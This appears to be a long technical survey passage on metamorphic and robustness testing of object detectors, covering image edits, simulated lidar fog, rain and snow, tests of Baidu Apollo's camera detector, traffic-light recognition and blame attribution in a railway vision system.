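MetaOD tests how adding an object to an image affects detection of the others. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a detector finds an object because of the object itself or because of its surroundings. Its two relations are that the detector should still find the object when everything else in the image changes, and should no longer find it when the object is removed and the rest is kept.

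They change the background in 25 ways and remove the object in 13. To change the background, they either turn it grey or move the object onto one of 12 pictures from an online search, blurring the object's edge or using a blending tool. To remove the object, they fill its outline with a plain colour, with the average or median colour of the surrounding pixels, or with a pattern from an inpainting tool, which extends the surroundings into the gap.

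Let u be the IoU of the detected box with the labelled box in the original picture, and u′ the best IoU with the labelled box after the edit. The two relations give these scores:

- background changed: 1 − max(0, u − u′)/u if the label is unchanged, and 0 otherwise
- object removed: max(0, u − u′)/u.

Tian and colleagues average each score over the edits, then take the mean of the two averages, which they call the object-relevancy score. Suppose a dog's box has an IoU of 0.8 in the original photograph and 0.6 on new backgrounds, and the best remaining box after the dog is removed has an IoU of 0.2. The first score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 and the second is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so their mean is also 0.75. A detector that misses the dog on every new background but still reports it after its removal scores 0.

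They applied this to ten detectors trained on COCO or on VOC, another public collection of photographs. Among detections with an IoU of at least 0.5, between 8.5% and 29.1% had a relevancy score of 0.5 or less, depending on the detector. The 28.3% for Faster R-CNN on VOC looks doubtful because it is based on only 918 detected objects out of 14,976, and the detector could not have reached its mAP of 78.3% without finding most of them.

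A low score does not always indicate a flaw in the detector. The removal score ignores labels, so if a tester removes a rider, the horse's box may overlap the rider's old position and count as a detection of the rider. Filling an object's outline with a plain colour also leaves a silhouette that a person could often still identify. Relying on the surroundings is sometimes sensible, because a distant pedestrian may be a smudge ten pixels tall that people could recognise on a pavement but not on a grey background.

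Tian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement only for a classifier, ResNet-152. They showed five students 100 photographs that the network had classified correctly despite low relevancy scores, with maps of the areas that had most influenced each answer. The students judged whether the basis for each answer was problematic. After answers that the students were unsure of were discarded, at least one student objected to 49 of the remaining 80. More than three students objected to 53.8% of the answers with scores below 0.1, but to only 5.6% of those with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, so the score does track human judgement, at least for classifiers. The method also needs labels to locate each object, so unlike MetaOD it does not spare the tester from labelling.

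Removing an object can also test whether a detector still finds the others, since the expected output is the source output minus the removed object's box. *Object Removal for Testing Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for driving scenes. Removal leaves no pasted cut-out in the picture, but the inpainting tool has to generate whatever was behind the object, and the object's shadow may remain on the road. *ROME* (2023), which tests image-captioning programs, provides some evidence on realism. People in its study rated pictures with an object removed as much more natural than those from a leading insertion tool, and about as natural as the originals.

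*ObjTest* inserts objects, removes them, and replaces one with another. It edits pictures from COCO, VOC and the driving dataset BDD100K to test three sizes of the detector YOLOv5. After every edit, it updates the human labels, for example by adding a box for an inserted object, and scores the detector against them. This exposes objects that the detector misses in both the original and the edited picture, which MetaOD can't do, but it works only on labelled pictures.

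*ObjTest* also changes the brightness, contrast or sharpness of whole pictures for comparison. *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) made a similar comparison on three classifiers. Edits to individual objects caused errors in 38.84% of the images they produced, and edits to whole images did so in 23.28%. The whole-image edits still exposed slightly more errors in total, an average of 1,697 per classifier against 1,517, because there were more of them.

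### Generative image editing

Diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise, can now draw a new object directly into a photograph, with matching light and shadow and without the hard edges of a cut-out. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) used one to replace objects in driving scenes with new renderings of the same objects, based on a different moment in the recording. BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar, detected the new versions with only a small loss of accuracy, although it had never been trained on such images. In one illustrated example, the boxes of the other objects stayed almost identical, as MetaOD's relation requires. However, replacing an object changes a scene less than adding one, and a failure rate can't be estimated from a single example.

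Diffusion editing introduces a different problem, because it usually changes more than the edited area. The common editing method compresses the whole photograph into a smaller set of numbers, draws the new content there and expands the result, which slightly alters every part of the picture. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied programs that try to recognise AI-generated pictures. When they restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the accuracy of commercial recognition services fell from over 90% to about 55%, close to guessing, because the services had been relying largely on the traces of compression.

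An object detector could also react to those traces. If a chair disappears from the output after a diffusion model adds a car, the car may not be the cause. Restoring the original pixels outside the edit would avoid this problem but could bring back a visible seam around the new object. The tester can instead compress and expand the source photograph without editing it, and run the detector on that version as a control. If the chair disappears there too, the car did not cause the loss.

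Generative tools also sometimes fail to make the requested change. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) describes how testers use numerical checks to keep an edit within the limits that a relation assumes, but such checks can be wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used an image editor to change the backgrounds of bird photographs while keeping the birds, and an AI model that reads images and text to verify each edit. The verifier accepted 92.5% of the edits, but a separate network trained to recognise backgrounds found the requested background in only 53% of the accepted edits.

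When an edit fails to change the background, the source and follow-up pictures are almost the same, so the relation is easy to satisfy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests (10%) break the relation, but only 530 of the pictures really have a new background. If all the violations come from those 530, the detector's true failure rate is 100/530, or 19%. An edit that damages the bird can instead raise the measured failure rate, because missing the bird may then be reasonable.

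## From 2020: Simulated rain, fog, snow and sensor noise in lidar scans

Real fog hides distant cars from the laser, so a program that adds fog to a lidar scan has to degrade the scan too. If the detector then misses one of those cars, the miss may not be an error. A tester therefore needs to know how much a given fog would hide before deciding which missed detections count as failures.

### What weather does to a laser pulse

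Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, trace the trouble that lidars have in bad weather to scattered light and to particles that block the view. For a surface that fills the laser beam, the lidar equation gives the power P that returns from a distance R:

P(R) = C × (ρ / R²) × e^(−2αR)

C is a constant of the lidar, ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, and α is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the air removes light from the beam. The factor of 2 is there because the light travels to the surface and back. In clear air α is almost zero, so the signal fades only with the square of the distance.

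Fog density is usually given as visibility V, the distance after which 5% of the light remains. *Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations*, by Teufel, Volk and colleagues, therefore sets the extinction coefficient to −ln(0.05)/V, or about 3/V. At a visibility of 50 metres, that is 0.06 per metre. Light that reaches a car 25 metres away and returns has travelled 50 metres, so 5% of it remains. For a car 50 metres away, only 0.25% remains.

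A lidar records a point only if the returning pulse stands out from the noise in its receiver. If a lidar can just detect a surface at 100 metres in clear air, then according to the equation it can detect the same surface only up to about 24 metres when the visibility is 50 metres.

The droplets also reflect light themselves, and those near the lidar can return a stronger signal than a more distant object. For a patch of fog 2 metres away and a car 25 metres away, the difference in distance alone makes the car's signal about 156 times weaker, and the fog between them weakens it by another factor of about 16. Even if the patch reflects only a thousandth as much light as the car, its return is more than twice as strong. A lidar that reports only the strongest return then records a point 2 metres away instead of one on the car.

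*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) simulated fog in the open-source driving simulator CARLA and found such false points mainly in directions with open space. At a wide junction they formed a ring around the car. This fits the comparison above, since a nearby wall returns enough light to outshine the droplets in front of it, while an open road does not. In thick fog the whole point cloud shrank to a small circle.

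Snow and rain have fewer and larger particles than fog, so they produce scattered points near the lidar and gaps further out. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), a simulator for rain, snow and fog, reproduces this difference on KITTI scans. Unlike its snow, its fog removes every point beyond a certain distance. The fog also blurs the remaining surfaces because the measured distances become less certain.

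### A fog simulator, point by point

Teufel and colleagues put fog at about 100 droplets per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times as many as rain. That is too many for a computer to model one by one, so their fog simulator uses probabilities. It takes a scan recorded in clear weather and treats each point, at distance d from the lidar, as follows:

1. It selects the point for a change with probability 1 − e^(−εd), which grows with distance.
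2. It deletes a selected point with a probability p that depends only on the visibility.
3. If it does not delete the selected point, it moves it towards the lidar. The new distance is the shortest one the lidar can measure plus a random amount that averages λ. The point also gets a random intensity between 0 and 32% of the maximum, a range that covers 95.7% of the false points in real fog recordings.
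4. A point that it did not select stays where it is, and its intensity falls by the factor e^(−2αd).

To find ε, p and λ, Teufel and colleagues altered clear scans until they resembled scans from a fog chamber with a known fog density. They measured the resemblance in two ways. The chamfer distance is the sum of the squared distances from each point in either scan to the nearest point in the other. The second measure compares how many points lie at each distance from the lidar.

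| Quantity, with V in metres | Fitted by chamfer distance | Fitted by point density |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.23 e^(−0.0082V) | 0.32 e^(−0.0220V) |
| p | 1 − 0.70 e^(−0.024V) | 1 − 0.63 e^(−0.020V) |
| λ | 2.31 − 0.00600V | 2.29 − 0.00846V |

At a visibility of 50 metres, the simulator with the chamfer fit selects about 953 out of 1,000 points at 20 metres. It deletes about 752 of these and moves about 201 to within a few metres of the lidar. The other 47 stay in place and keep 9% of their intensity. With the density fit, about 119 stay in place.

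The two fits disagree far more in thin fog. At a visibility of 200 metres, the chamfer fit changes 59% of the points at 20 metres and the density fit changes 8%. Both fits come from the same chamber recordings, so a violation rate for "fog with 200 metres of visibility" means little unless the tester also names the fit.

The formulas also ignore reflectivity, so a number plate, which reflects light straight back, vanishes as easily as a black tyre. They assume that fog is equally dense everywhere. Chamber measurements also cover only a confined space. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) criticises an earlier simulator because it aimed only to reproduce measurements from a chamber 30 metres long.

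### Rain and snow, drop by drop

For rain, Teufel and colleagues fill the space around the lidar with randomly placed spherical drops up to 6 millimetres wide and trace about a hundred rays per scan point, spread across the width of the beam. If more than 15% of the rays hit drops, the simulator changes the point. It moves the point to a single drop if that drop accounts for more than 80% of the hits, and otherwise deletes the point. For example, if 20 of 101 rays hit drops and 17 of those hit the same one, the simulator moves the point to that drop.

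False points cluster near the lidar because the beam is narrower there. The simulated beam is about 2 millimetres wide at 1 metre, so one drop can cover all of it. At 50 metres it is 10 centimetres wide, and one drop can cover only a small part of it.

The simulator models snow the same way, but with larger particles and different thresholds. It also lowers the intensity of the remaining points by 10% for wet surfaces. For snowy surfaces, it raises the intensity by 25%, because real snow-covered roads returned about that much more light than clear roads. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, another snow simulator, by Hahner and colleagues, samples flakes separately for each laser line and also models wet ground.

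Teufel and colleagues tested the detector PointPillars, trained only on KITTI's ordinary scans, on KITTI recordings with simulated weather. Its mAP fell by 37 to 40 percentage points in fog, about 32 in rain and 26 to 28 in snow. Results were worst for pedestrians and cyclists, whose AP dropped to zero in fog. Pedestrian AP sometimes rose slightly as the rain got heavier, because the noise suppressed some false detections while the detector still found the real pedestrians. A higher score in worse weather therefore doesn't prove that the test contains a mistake.

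### Whether simulated weather resembles real weather

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, checked two simulators by training neural networks to recognise snow and fog in real lidar recordings, then testing them on KITTI scans with snow from LISA or fog from the 2021 fog simulator. The networks were 97.1% accurate for snow and 92.6% accurate for fog.

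The snow result is reassuring. The fog result is harder to interpret, because the same network was right only 80% of the time on real fog recordings that it had not trained on. It recognised simulated fog more easily than real fog, perhaps because simulated fog is more uniform. Li and colleagues also found that simulated fog was much closer to real fog (a distance of 0.03) than clear weather was (0.13), at least in the features that the network uses.

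Another way to check simulated fog is to train a detector on it, which should improve the detector's performance in real fog if the simulation is realistic. In *Enhancing Robustness of LiDAR-Based Perception in Adverse Weather using Point Cloud Augmentations*, Teufel, Gamerdinger and colleagues trained the detector Voxel R-CNN on clear recordings from the Seeing Through Fog dataset and tested it on that dataset's real fog, snow and rain. The table gives its AP for cars of moderate difficulty, in per cent.

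| Change to the training scans | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 20.5 | 11.4 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| Simulated fog (chamfer fit) | 32.1 | 29.5 | 20.9 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Simulated snow | 28.6 | 25.1 | 16.2 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| Simulated rain | 24.3 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 21.2 | 14.6 |
| Whole scan shifted at random | 34.3 | 30.9 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 28.8 |

Simulated fog improved the detector in every kind of weather, but so did shifting the scans, which has nothing to do with weather. The simulator beat the shift only in dense fog, by 3.3 points, which is the best evidence in the table that it captures something specific to fog. Simulated rain made the detector worse in real rain. That result may not mean the method is flawed, because the real rain set has only 118 scans and the rain simulator traced 11 rays per point instead of about a hundred to save time.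 All the gains are somewhat inflated, because the strength of each simulator was tuned on the same real recordings used for the test.

### LiRTest and the trouble with invariance

*LiRTest* (2022), presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA, used simulated weather in metamorphic testing. Its developers describe it as the first automated tool for testing lidar-based autonomous vehicles. It makes follow-up scans with weather operators and affine operators, such as shifts and rotations, then checks the detectors' outputs against a metamorphic relation designed for driving systems. The tests exposed errors in several 3D detectors under various driving conditions, and retraining on the generated scans made the detectors more precise.

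The generated scans also activated different neurons in the networks. Testers value this because it suggests that the scans exercise parts of a network that other tests miss, similar to code coverage in software testing. But thick enough fog makes any detector fail, and unusual scans will activate different neurons, so neither the failures nor the neuron activations show that the detectors were at fault.

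A formula gives the correct boxes after an affine change, but invariance, D(T(x)) = D(x), fails for weather even though rain does not move the cars. By the lidar equation, weather can reduce the light that returns from a car. If a car 40 metres away no longer returns any light, a detector that still reports it is guessing, yet its output would satisfy the relation.

A tester can keep the simulated weather mild enough that it is fair to expect the same detections with and without it. *TigAug*, for instance, sets its simulated fog and snow to a fixed low strength. People still judged 27.9% of its traffic light images unnatural, and a low strength leaves out severe weather, when a driver would most want to know what the car can detect.

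Sensor noise is a simpler case. A lidar's distance measurements are always slightly off, and a detector that cannot handle errors as large as its own sensor's is faulty in any weather, so it is fair to require invariance. This requirement is also demanding, because Pham and colleagues changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5% with shifts of less than two centimetres.

### Tolerating a loss of accuracy

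A tester can allow the output to get worse by up to a set amount instead of requiring it to stay the same. *DeepTest* (2017) did this for steering angles, allowing the angle on an altered photograph to vary by about as much as the network's normal error on the unaltered ones.

For detectors, the natural quantity is the drop in AP, which corruption benchmarks report. A corruption here is any systematic damage to the input. Li and colleagues applied 25 of them at six strengths to all 7,481 labelled KITTI scans, producing 1,122,150 altered scans. Besides weather, the list contains:

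- noise along the laser beam, as from strong sunlight or a vibrating sensor, and stray points like those from dust
- missing points, beams or whole laser layers
- changes to single objects, such as gaps, extra points, rotation, or stretching a car into a different shape.

They ran eight detectors on these scans, and accuracy fell by 11.01% on average. Detectors that group points into voxels were mostly more robust than those that process points directly, probably because a stray point matters less once it is combined with its neighbours. Detectors that draw boxes in one pass were also mostly more robust than those that propose boxes and then refine them. Cleaning the scans before detection, or training on altered ones, still left a drop of more than 10%.

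*Robo3D* (Kong, 2023) covers a smaller set of lidar corruptions, again with weather, outside disturbances such as insects and bumpy roads, and sensor faults. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, 2023) extends the idea to cameras.

Like *ObjTest*, these benchmarks compare the detector's output with human labels, whereas a metamorphic test would compare it with the detector's output on the clean scan.

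A limit on the AP drop is easy to apply but doesn't show which objects the detector lost. A five-point loss could come from missing cars 60 metres away that no lidar could have detected through the fog, or from missing pedestrians directly in front of the car. False detections also lower AP, so a detector that misses more pedestrians but makes fewer false detections may score almost the same as before.

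### Requiring only what the laser can still see

The simulator allows a better criterion because it tracks which points it removed. The tester can count the points left inside each box that the detector drew on the clean scan, and require the detector to keep the box only if enough remain. The next table applies the two fog fits, at a visibility of 50 metres, to a car that returns 300 points at 20 metres in clear air. The number of points falls with the square of the distance.

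| Distance | Clear air | Fog, chamfer fit | Fog, density fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 1,200 | 261 | 414 |
| 20 metres | 300 | 14 | 36 |
| 40 metres | 75 | 0 | 1 |

Missing the car at 40 metres does not count as a detector error under either fit. At 10 metres the car has hundreds of points, so a miss does count. At 20 metres the result depends on the minimum number of points the tester sets, and the choice of fit may decide it. A limit on distance alone would be simpler, but it would treat a lorry and a child at 20 metres alike.

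Teufel, Gamerdinger and colleagues tried a similar rule for training. They deleted the label of any object with too few points, so that the detector would not learn to report objects it could not detect. The best minimum in their search was 14 points, but the rule did not help in light fog, where AP fell from 20.5% to 19.0%. This result is weak evidence about the rule's value in a test, where the aim is to decide whether the detector is at fault for a missing box rather than to prevent one.

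Li and colleagues found that corruptions also caused false detections in all eight detectors. Teufel, Gamerdinger and colleagues cite a case in which a car braked hard because its detector mistook the spray behind another vehicle for an obstacle. Simulated fog and rain add no cars to the scene, so every box on the altered scan should have a partner on the clean one, or D(T(x)) ⊆ D(x). This reverses Zhou and Sun's relation. It applies at any fog density, because poor visibility does not justify reporting a car that isn't there. An extra box around a real car also reveals an error, since the detector missed that car on the clean scan. A detector that reports nothing would pass, so the relation needs to be used with the point-count rule.

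Another way to reduce unfair failures is to count only failures that would matter to the driver. Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, ran half a million metamorphic tests on five lidar detectors, using seven kinds of altered scan derived from interviews with industry experts. About 48,000 tests failed when judged by IoU, and in only 342 of those did a road user's box move out of the lane the car was expected to drive in. That is few enough to inspect by hand, but the criterion discards more than 99% of the failures, which is justified only if they don't matter to the driver.

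Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, use reinforcement learning to search simulated bad weather for the most likely failures, without requiring equal outputs. A failure that needs an unlikely pattern of raindrops ranks below one that ordinary rain could cause.

### Detectors in real snow

Real bad weather does not always lower a detector's score. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five detectors on two sets of recordings from snowy roads and found that AP rose as the snowfall got heavier.

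One set, WADS-3D, comes from Michigan's Upper Peninsula and contains 30,104 labelled cars. Yang and Bos tested detectors on it that had been trained only on KITTI's clear scans. The other set, CADC, was recorded in Canada with a lidar that has half as many lasers, so they first retrained the detectors on half of the set, with the falling snow filtered out. They sorted the scans by how many points came from snowflakes. In WADS-3D, these points made up between 0.7% and 28% of a scan. The AP of all five detectors rose with the amount of snow in WADS-3D, and less steadily in CADC.

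To measure the effect of the flakes themselves, they filtered out the snow points and reran the detectors. This raised AP by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D, so falling snow does harm detection, but it made almost no difference on CADC. The upward trend remained in both sets after filtering, so something other than the flakes was making the cars easier to find.

The cause appears to be the number of points per car. Cars returned more points in heavier snow, with a correlation of 0.82 in WADS-3D and 0.73 in CADC, although the cars in WADS-3D were not significantly closer to the lidar. The number of points was also among the best predictors of whether a detector found a car, and the amount of snowfall was among the worst. Yang and Bos think snow makes a car bigger and gives it a matt surface that scatters light in all directions, whereas shiny paint can deflect a laser pulse away from the lidar.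 Their separate measurements of clean and snow-covered cars support this. Some of the extra points may be flakes hovering close to the cars, which the lidar cannot distinguish from the bodywork.

The heavy-snow scans in this comparison show different streets and cars from the light-snow scans, so the weather is not the only thing that changes. The same objection applies to the real fog results for Voxel R-CNN, whose AP halved between clear weather and dense fog. It also applies to a 2024 study that reported drops of up to 50% in heavy snow after combining four datasets from different lidars, a method Yang and Bos criticise. A metamorphic test avoids this problem because a simulator applied to one scan changes only the weather. Filtering snow from a real scan does nearly the same in reverse, although a filter cannot restore the surfaces that the flakes hid.

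But existing snow simulators mostly add falling snow and leave out settled snow. The one by Teufel, Volk and colleagues brightens snowy surfaces without making the cars any larger. A detector's failure rate under simulated snow therefore estimates the harm from falling snow, and probably overstates how often the detector would miss a snow-covered car. Nobody knows yet whether this is also true for pedestrians, because Yang and Bos evaluated only cars. They plan to test whether small targets benefit at all from the snow on them, or only lose light to the snow in front of them.

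## From 2021: Tests of detectors built for cars and railways

The lidar detectors in the snow tests were research models, but carmakers and railways need to know how the detectors in their own vehicles behave. Since 2021, testers have applied metamorphic relations to camera detectors meant for cars and trains. They found many violations, but almost no replies from the makers are on record.

### Brightness and Apollo's camera module

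Apollo uses its cameras to detect traffic lights, lane lines and obstacles. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, presented in May 2023, tests the obstacle detector. Lead author Yifan Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Validating Autonomous Driving* (2025), identifies the detector as a YOLO model that Apollo used before version 7.0.

The testers divided each road image into two zones with a straight horizontal or vertical line. One zone contained the obstacles that the detector had found, and the testers brightened the other. The first relation requires the detector to find the same obstacles however bright the other zone is. The second requires it to find the same obstacles when the brightened zone grows or shrinks, as long as the zone's edge doesn't touch an obstacle's box.

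Zhang justifies these relations by the way YOLO works. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for each cell, so Zhang reasons that pixels far from an obstacle's cells should not affect its detection. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found that pixels outside an object's box can change its detection. The relations are still reasonable, because a pedestrian is still on the road when the sky is brighter.

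To check the assumption, Zhang shows an obstacle that the detector lost when part of the surroundings became brighter and found again when the bright zone came closer. Zhang takes the recovery as proof that pixels outside the box don't matter, but the earlier loss means that they did. The example is consistent with the obstacle's score being close to the confidence threshold.

The study covered more than 2,000 images, with 20 positions of the dividing line and ten levels of brightness. A program first compared the number of obstacles in the outputs, and any difference was a violation. If the counts were equal, it cut each detected obstacle out of the image and compared the cut-outs by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. An obstacle whose best match scored below 0.8 was also a violation. The second check can catch a lost pedestrian when a false detection keeps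 the count the same, which Zhou and Sun's count of lidar obstacles could not. But it ignores position, so two similar cars can match each other. As Zhang describes it, it also ignores class, so a pedestrian relabelled as a cyclist would pass.

Most violations occurred when the edge of the bright zone was near an obstacle, and in one of them the detector missed a pedestrian. Zhang then applied the ten worst layouts from this first round to other frames from the same recording, which gave 1,000 altered images. When the bright zone covered the top 61% to 65% of the image, most layouts broke the relation in more than 40% of cases. This rate is not typical, because only the worst layouts were used.

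The amount of brightening hardly mattered, since each of the ten levels accounted for a similar share of the violations. If the extra light were confusing the detector, more light should usually have caused more violations. The cause may instead be something all ten levels share, such as the straight edge across the picture, which a real camera would rarely produce. It may also be the editing program's conversion of the image to a colour format that stores brightness separately, and back again. Zhang reports no test of the detector on images that were converted but not brightened, which would have shown whether the conversion causes violations.

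Zhang also looked at consecutive video frames, because Apollo stops tracking an object that it has not detected for three frames in a row. The table shows the number of obstacles detected in seven frames of a one-second scene.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Partly brightened | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Only the first four frames count as violations, because the original count was unstable in the others. Even for those four, whether Apollo would have lost track of anything cannot be determined from the counts. The brightened version has one obstacle too few in frames 1, 2 and 4 but one too many in frame 3, and the same obstacle may or may not have been missing throughout.

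Zhang records no reply from Baidu about these violations. The 2023 paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for the Chinese carmaker NIO and none for Baidu. Its industrial case study is about the test software, which Zhang adapted to another system so that testers could run several scenarios at once instead of starting each by hand.

### When the tester is mistaken

Before the brightness tests, Zhang had found an apparent error in Apollo that turned out to be a mistake in the test. Zhang calls this kind of test metamorphic exploration. The tester states a relation as a guess about how the system works, and a violation can reveal either a defect in the system or a flaw in the guess.

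In simulation, Apollo drove up behind a slower car and then followed it at the same speed. Zhang read the distance between the two cars from Apollo's live display and also calculated it from the positions in the recorded data. The two distances should have been equal, but the displayed distance settled at a constant value while the calculated distance kept growing.

The growth stopped when Zhang repeated the test with the other car parked, which was the clue to the cause. Apollo records its own position and the positions of obstacles at different rates, and Zhang had aligned only the first entries of the two lists before matching the rest one by one. Suppose one list has 100 entries per second and the other has 10. Their fiftieth entries then come from 0.5 seconds and 5 seconds after the start. A car moving at 10 km/h covers 12.5 metres in those 4.5 seconds, and the error grows with each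 entry. A parked car's position is the same in every entry, so the mismatch causes no error. After talking to experienced Apollo developers, Zhang read both positions at the same moment while the simulation was running, and the two distances agreed almost exactly.

Detector tests can go wrong in the same way. The brightness relations, for example, depend on a guess about how YOLO uses its grid, so a violation could mean that the guess is wrong or that the detector has a fault.

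Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the whole Apollo driving system on unrealistic scenes in which obstacles suddenly appeared or vanished, then used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. The rate of genuine failures was 3.7%. They reported some of these failures to the Apollo team, which confirmed them.

### Traffic lights

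Traffic lights need a different relation, because their colour matters as much as their position. In *Metamorphic Testing for Traffic Light Recognition in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Bai, Fan and colleagues changed the colour of the light in a photograph. According to *TigAug*, they marked the lit bulb and filled it with a single colour, such as pure red.

*TigAug* produces a more natural picture. It cuts out the whole traffic light, fills the gap from the surroundings, changes red to green or green to red, and turns the light upside down so that the red lamp is still at the top. It then blends the light back into the photograph. It does this to every red and green light in the picture, so that two lights for the same lane still agree, and it changes a "stop" arrow into a "go" arrow. Other edits move, add, shrink or rotate lights, and seven more simulate weather and camera faults.

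The experiment covered four detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD), each trained on two public sets of road images. One of these sets, LISA, is unrelated to the lidar weather simulator of the same name. The edits lowered mAP by an average of 39.8% of its original value. For YOLOv5 on LISA, it fell from 61.5% to 42.2%. The detectors missed traffic lights, confused their colours and mistook the rear lights of cars for traffic lights. Sometimes they found the light that the tool had edited but lost an unedited one beside it, similar to how detectors lose objects when MetaOD pastes another into the image.

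Part of the loss may be harmless. The mAP here includes strict IoU cut-offs, which penalise even slight shifts in the boxes around small objects such as traffic lights. The largest loss, 63.9%, came from rotating traffic lights by 90 degrees, and a detector trained on streets in California has probably seen few horizontal ones. This gap in its training matters only if the car will drive where such lights are common.

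Fog reduced performance by 50.3%, but in many of the foggy and snowy pictures that people rejected as unnatural, even a person could not see the light. The 63.5% drop under motion blur is better evidence of faults, because people judged fewer than one in ten of the blurred pictures unnatural.

After retraining on pictures with all twelve edits, YOLOv5 scored 60.8% on the edited test pictures, nearly as high as the original detector scored on unedited ones. So most edited pictures must have contained enough information to find the lights, and the original detector had failed to use it. This argument is weaker for lights that the tool had cut out and pasted back, because the retrained detector could have learned to recognise traces of the pasting.

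The scores come from human labels that the tool updates after each edit, as in *ObjTest*. They therefore measure errors directly, but not how many pairs of outputs broke a relation. The tests used models trained for the experiment, not the detector in any particular car. Such errors do occur in products. *TigAug* cites a case in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow light and slowed down on a motorway.

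### An industrial road detector

If a commercial detector misses a tenth of the cars when the tester adds noise, the detector may be poor or the noise may be severe. *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System* (2022) addresses this by running reference models on the same kinds of altered images as an industrial road detector. If the reference models lose about as many objects, the alteration is probably the cause, whereas a larger loss in the industrial system suggests a weakness specific to it. The comparison identified areas for improvement in both the system and the metrics.

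*Robustness Testing of an Industrial Road Object Detection System* (Wozniak, Duong and colleagues, 2023) continued this work, and *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems* (Wozniak, Segura and Mazo, 2024) added a general method and lessons from two industrial cases. Published tests are hard to adapt to a particular product without guidelines. For example, a company has to decide which weather conditions its camera will operate in and how much drift its planner can tolerate.

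In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues worked with the ship-certification company DNV to apply similar relations to underwater robots, testing two models that describe or classify images.

### Dividing the blame in a railway vision system

A vehicle's vision system often contains several networks that pass results to one another, so a wrong final output does not show which of them failed. *SETA* is a method for attributing failures to the individual networks. Its main example is a vision system for an autonomous railway maintenance vehicle, which Warnicke and Jönsson described in 2021. A small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, finds signals, speed signs, road crossings and other objects. For some kinds of object, it then calls one of five classifiers for more detail, such as the speed limit on a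 sign.

The method takes images from RailSem19, a public set photographed from the front of trains, and adds simulated weather, blur or noise. For each pair of original and altered images, it does the following:

1. It runs the system on the original image and records each network's output and which networks ran.
2. It does the same for the altered image.
3. It gives each network a score of 1 if all its relations hold and 0 otherwise.
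4. It multiplies the scores. If the product is 0, the test counts as a system failure.
5. In each failed test, it adds a point to every network that broke a relation, and a point to every network that ran in only one of the two runs.
6. It divides each network's points by the number of failed tests, then divides the results by their sum, so that the shares of blame add up to 1.

Suppose ten tests fail, and the detector has 8 points, the speed-sign classifier 4 and the signal classifier 2. Their scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.4. The detector's share of the blame is 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and the classifiers' shares are 29% and 14%.

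The shares depend on the relations. A classifier must give both images the same label. The detector must report no object that it did not report in the original image, and each remaining box must keep its label and have an IoU above 0.9 with the original box. This cut-off is strict enough that a signal 19 pixels wide fails if its box shifts sideways by one pixel, but the relation allows the detector to lose objects.

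This can attribute a fault to the wrong network. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the detector has broken no relation, but the speed-sign classifier ran only on the clear image. The description does not specify how to score a network that ran only once. Depending on the choice, the test either passes, if nothing else went wrong, or adds points to the classifier, which never received the sign. The miss does not count against the detector in either case. A relation that also required the detector to keep detecting clearly visible objects would correct this.

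The table gives some of the published blame scores. The last column is their sum. The other classifiers never ran.

| Change to the image | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

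These numbers are probably simple error rates, since another passage describes them as the erroneous predictions of each model. They cannot be the shares from step 6, which would add up to 1 in every row, or the scores before the final division, which would add up to at least 1 because every failed test adds at least one point. The low values for impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, may mean that the detector handles this noise well or that it finds almost nothing in the noisy images.

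The paper checks the method on three image classifiers with known accuracy. The estimates were within two percentage points of the true values but ranked the wrong classifier last. The two weakest classifiers were only 0.16 points apart, so the wrong ranking shows the method's limited precision more than a serious error.

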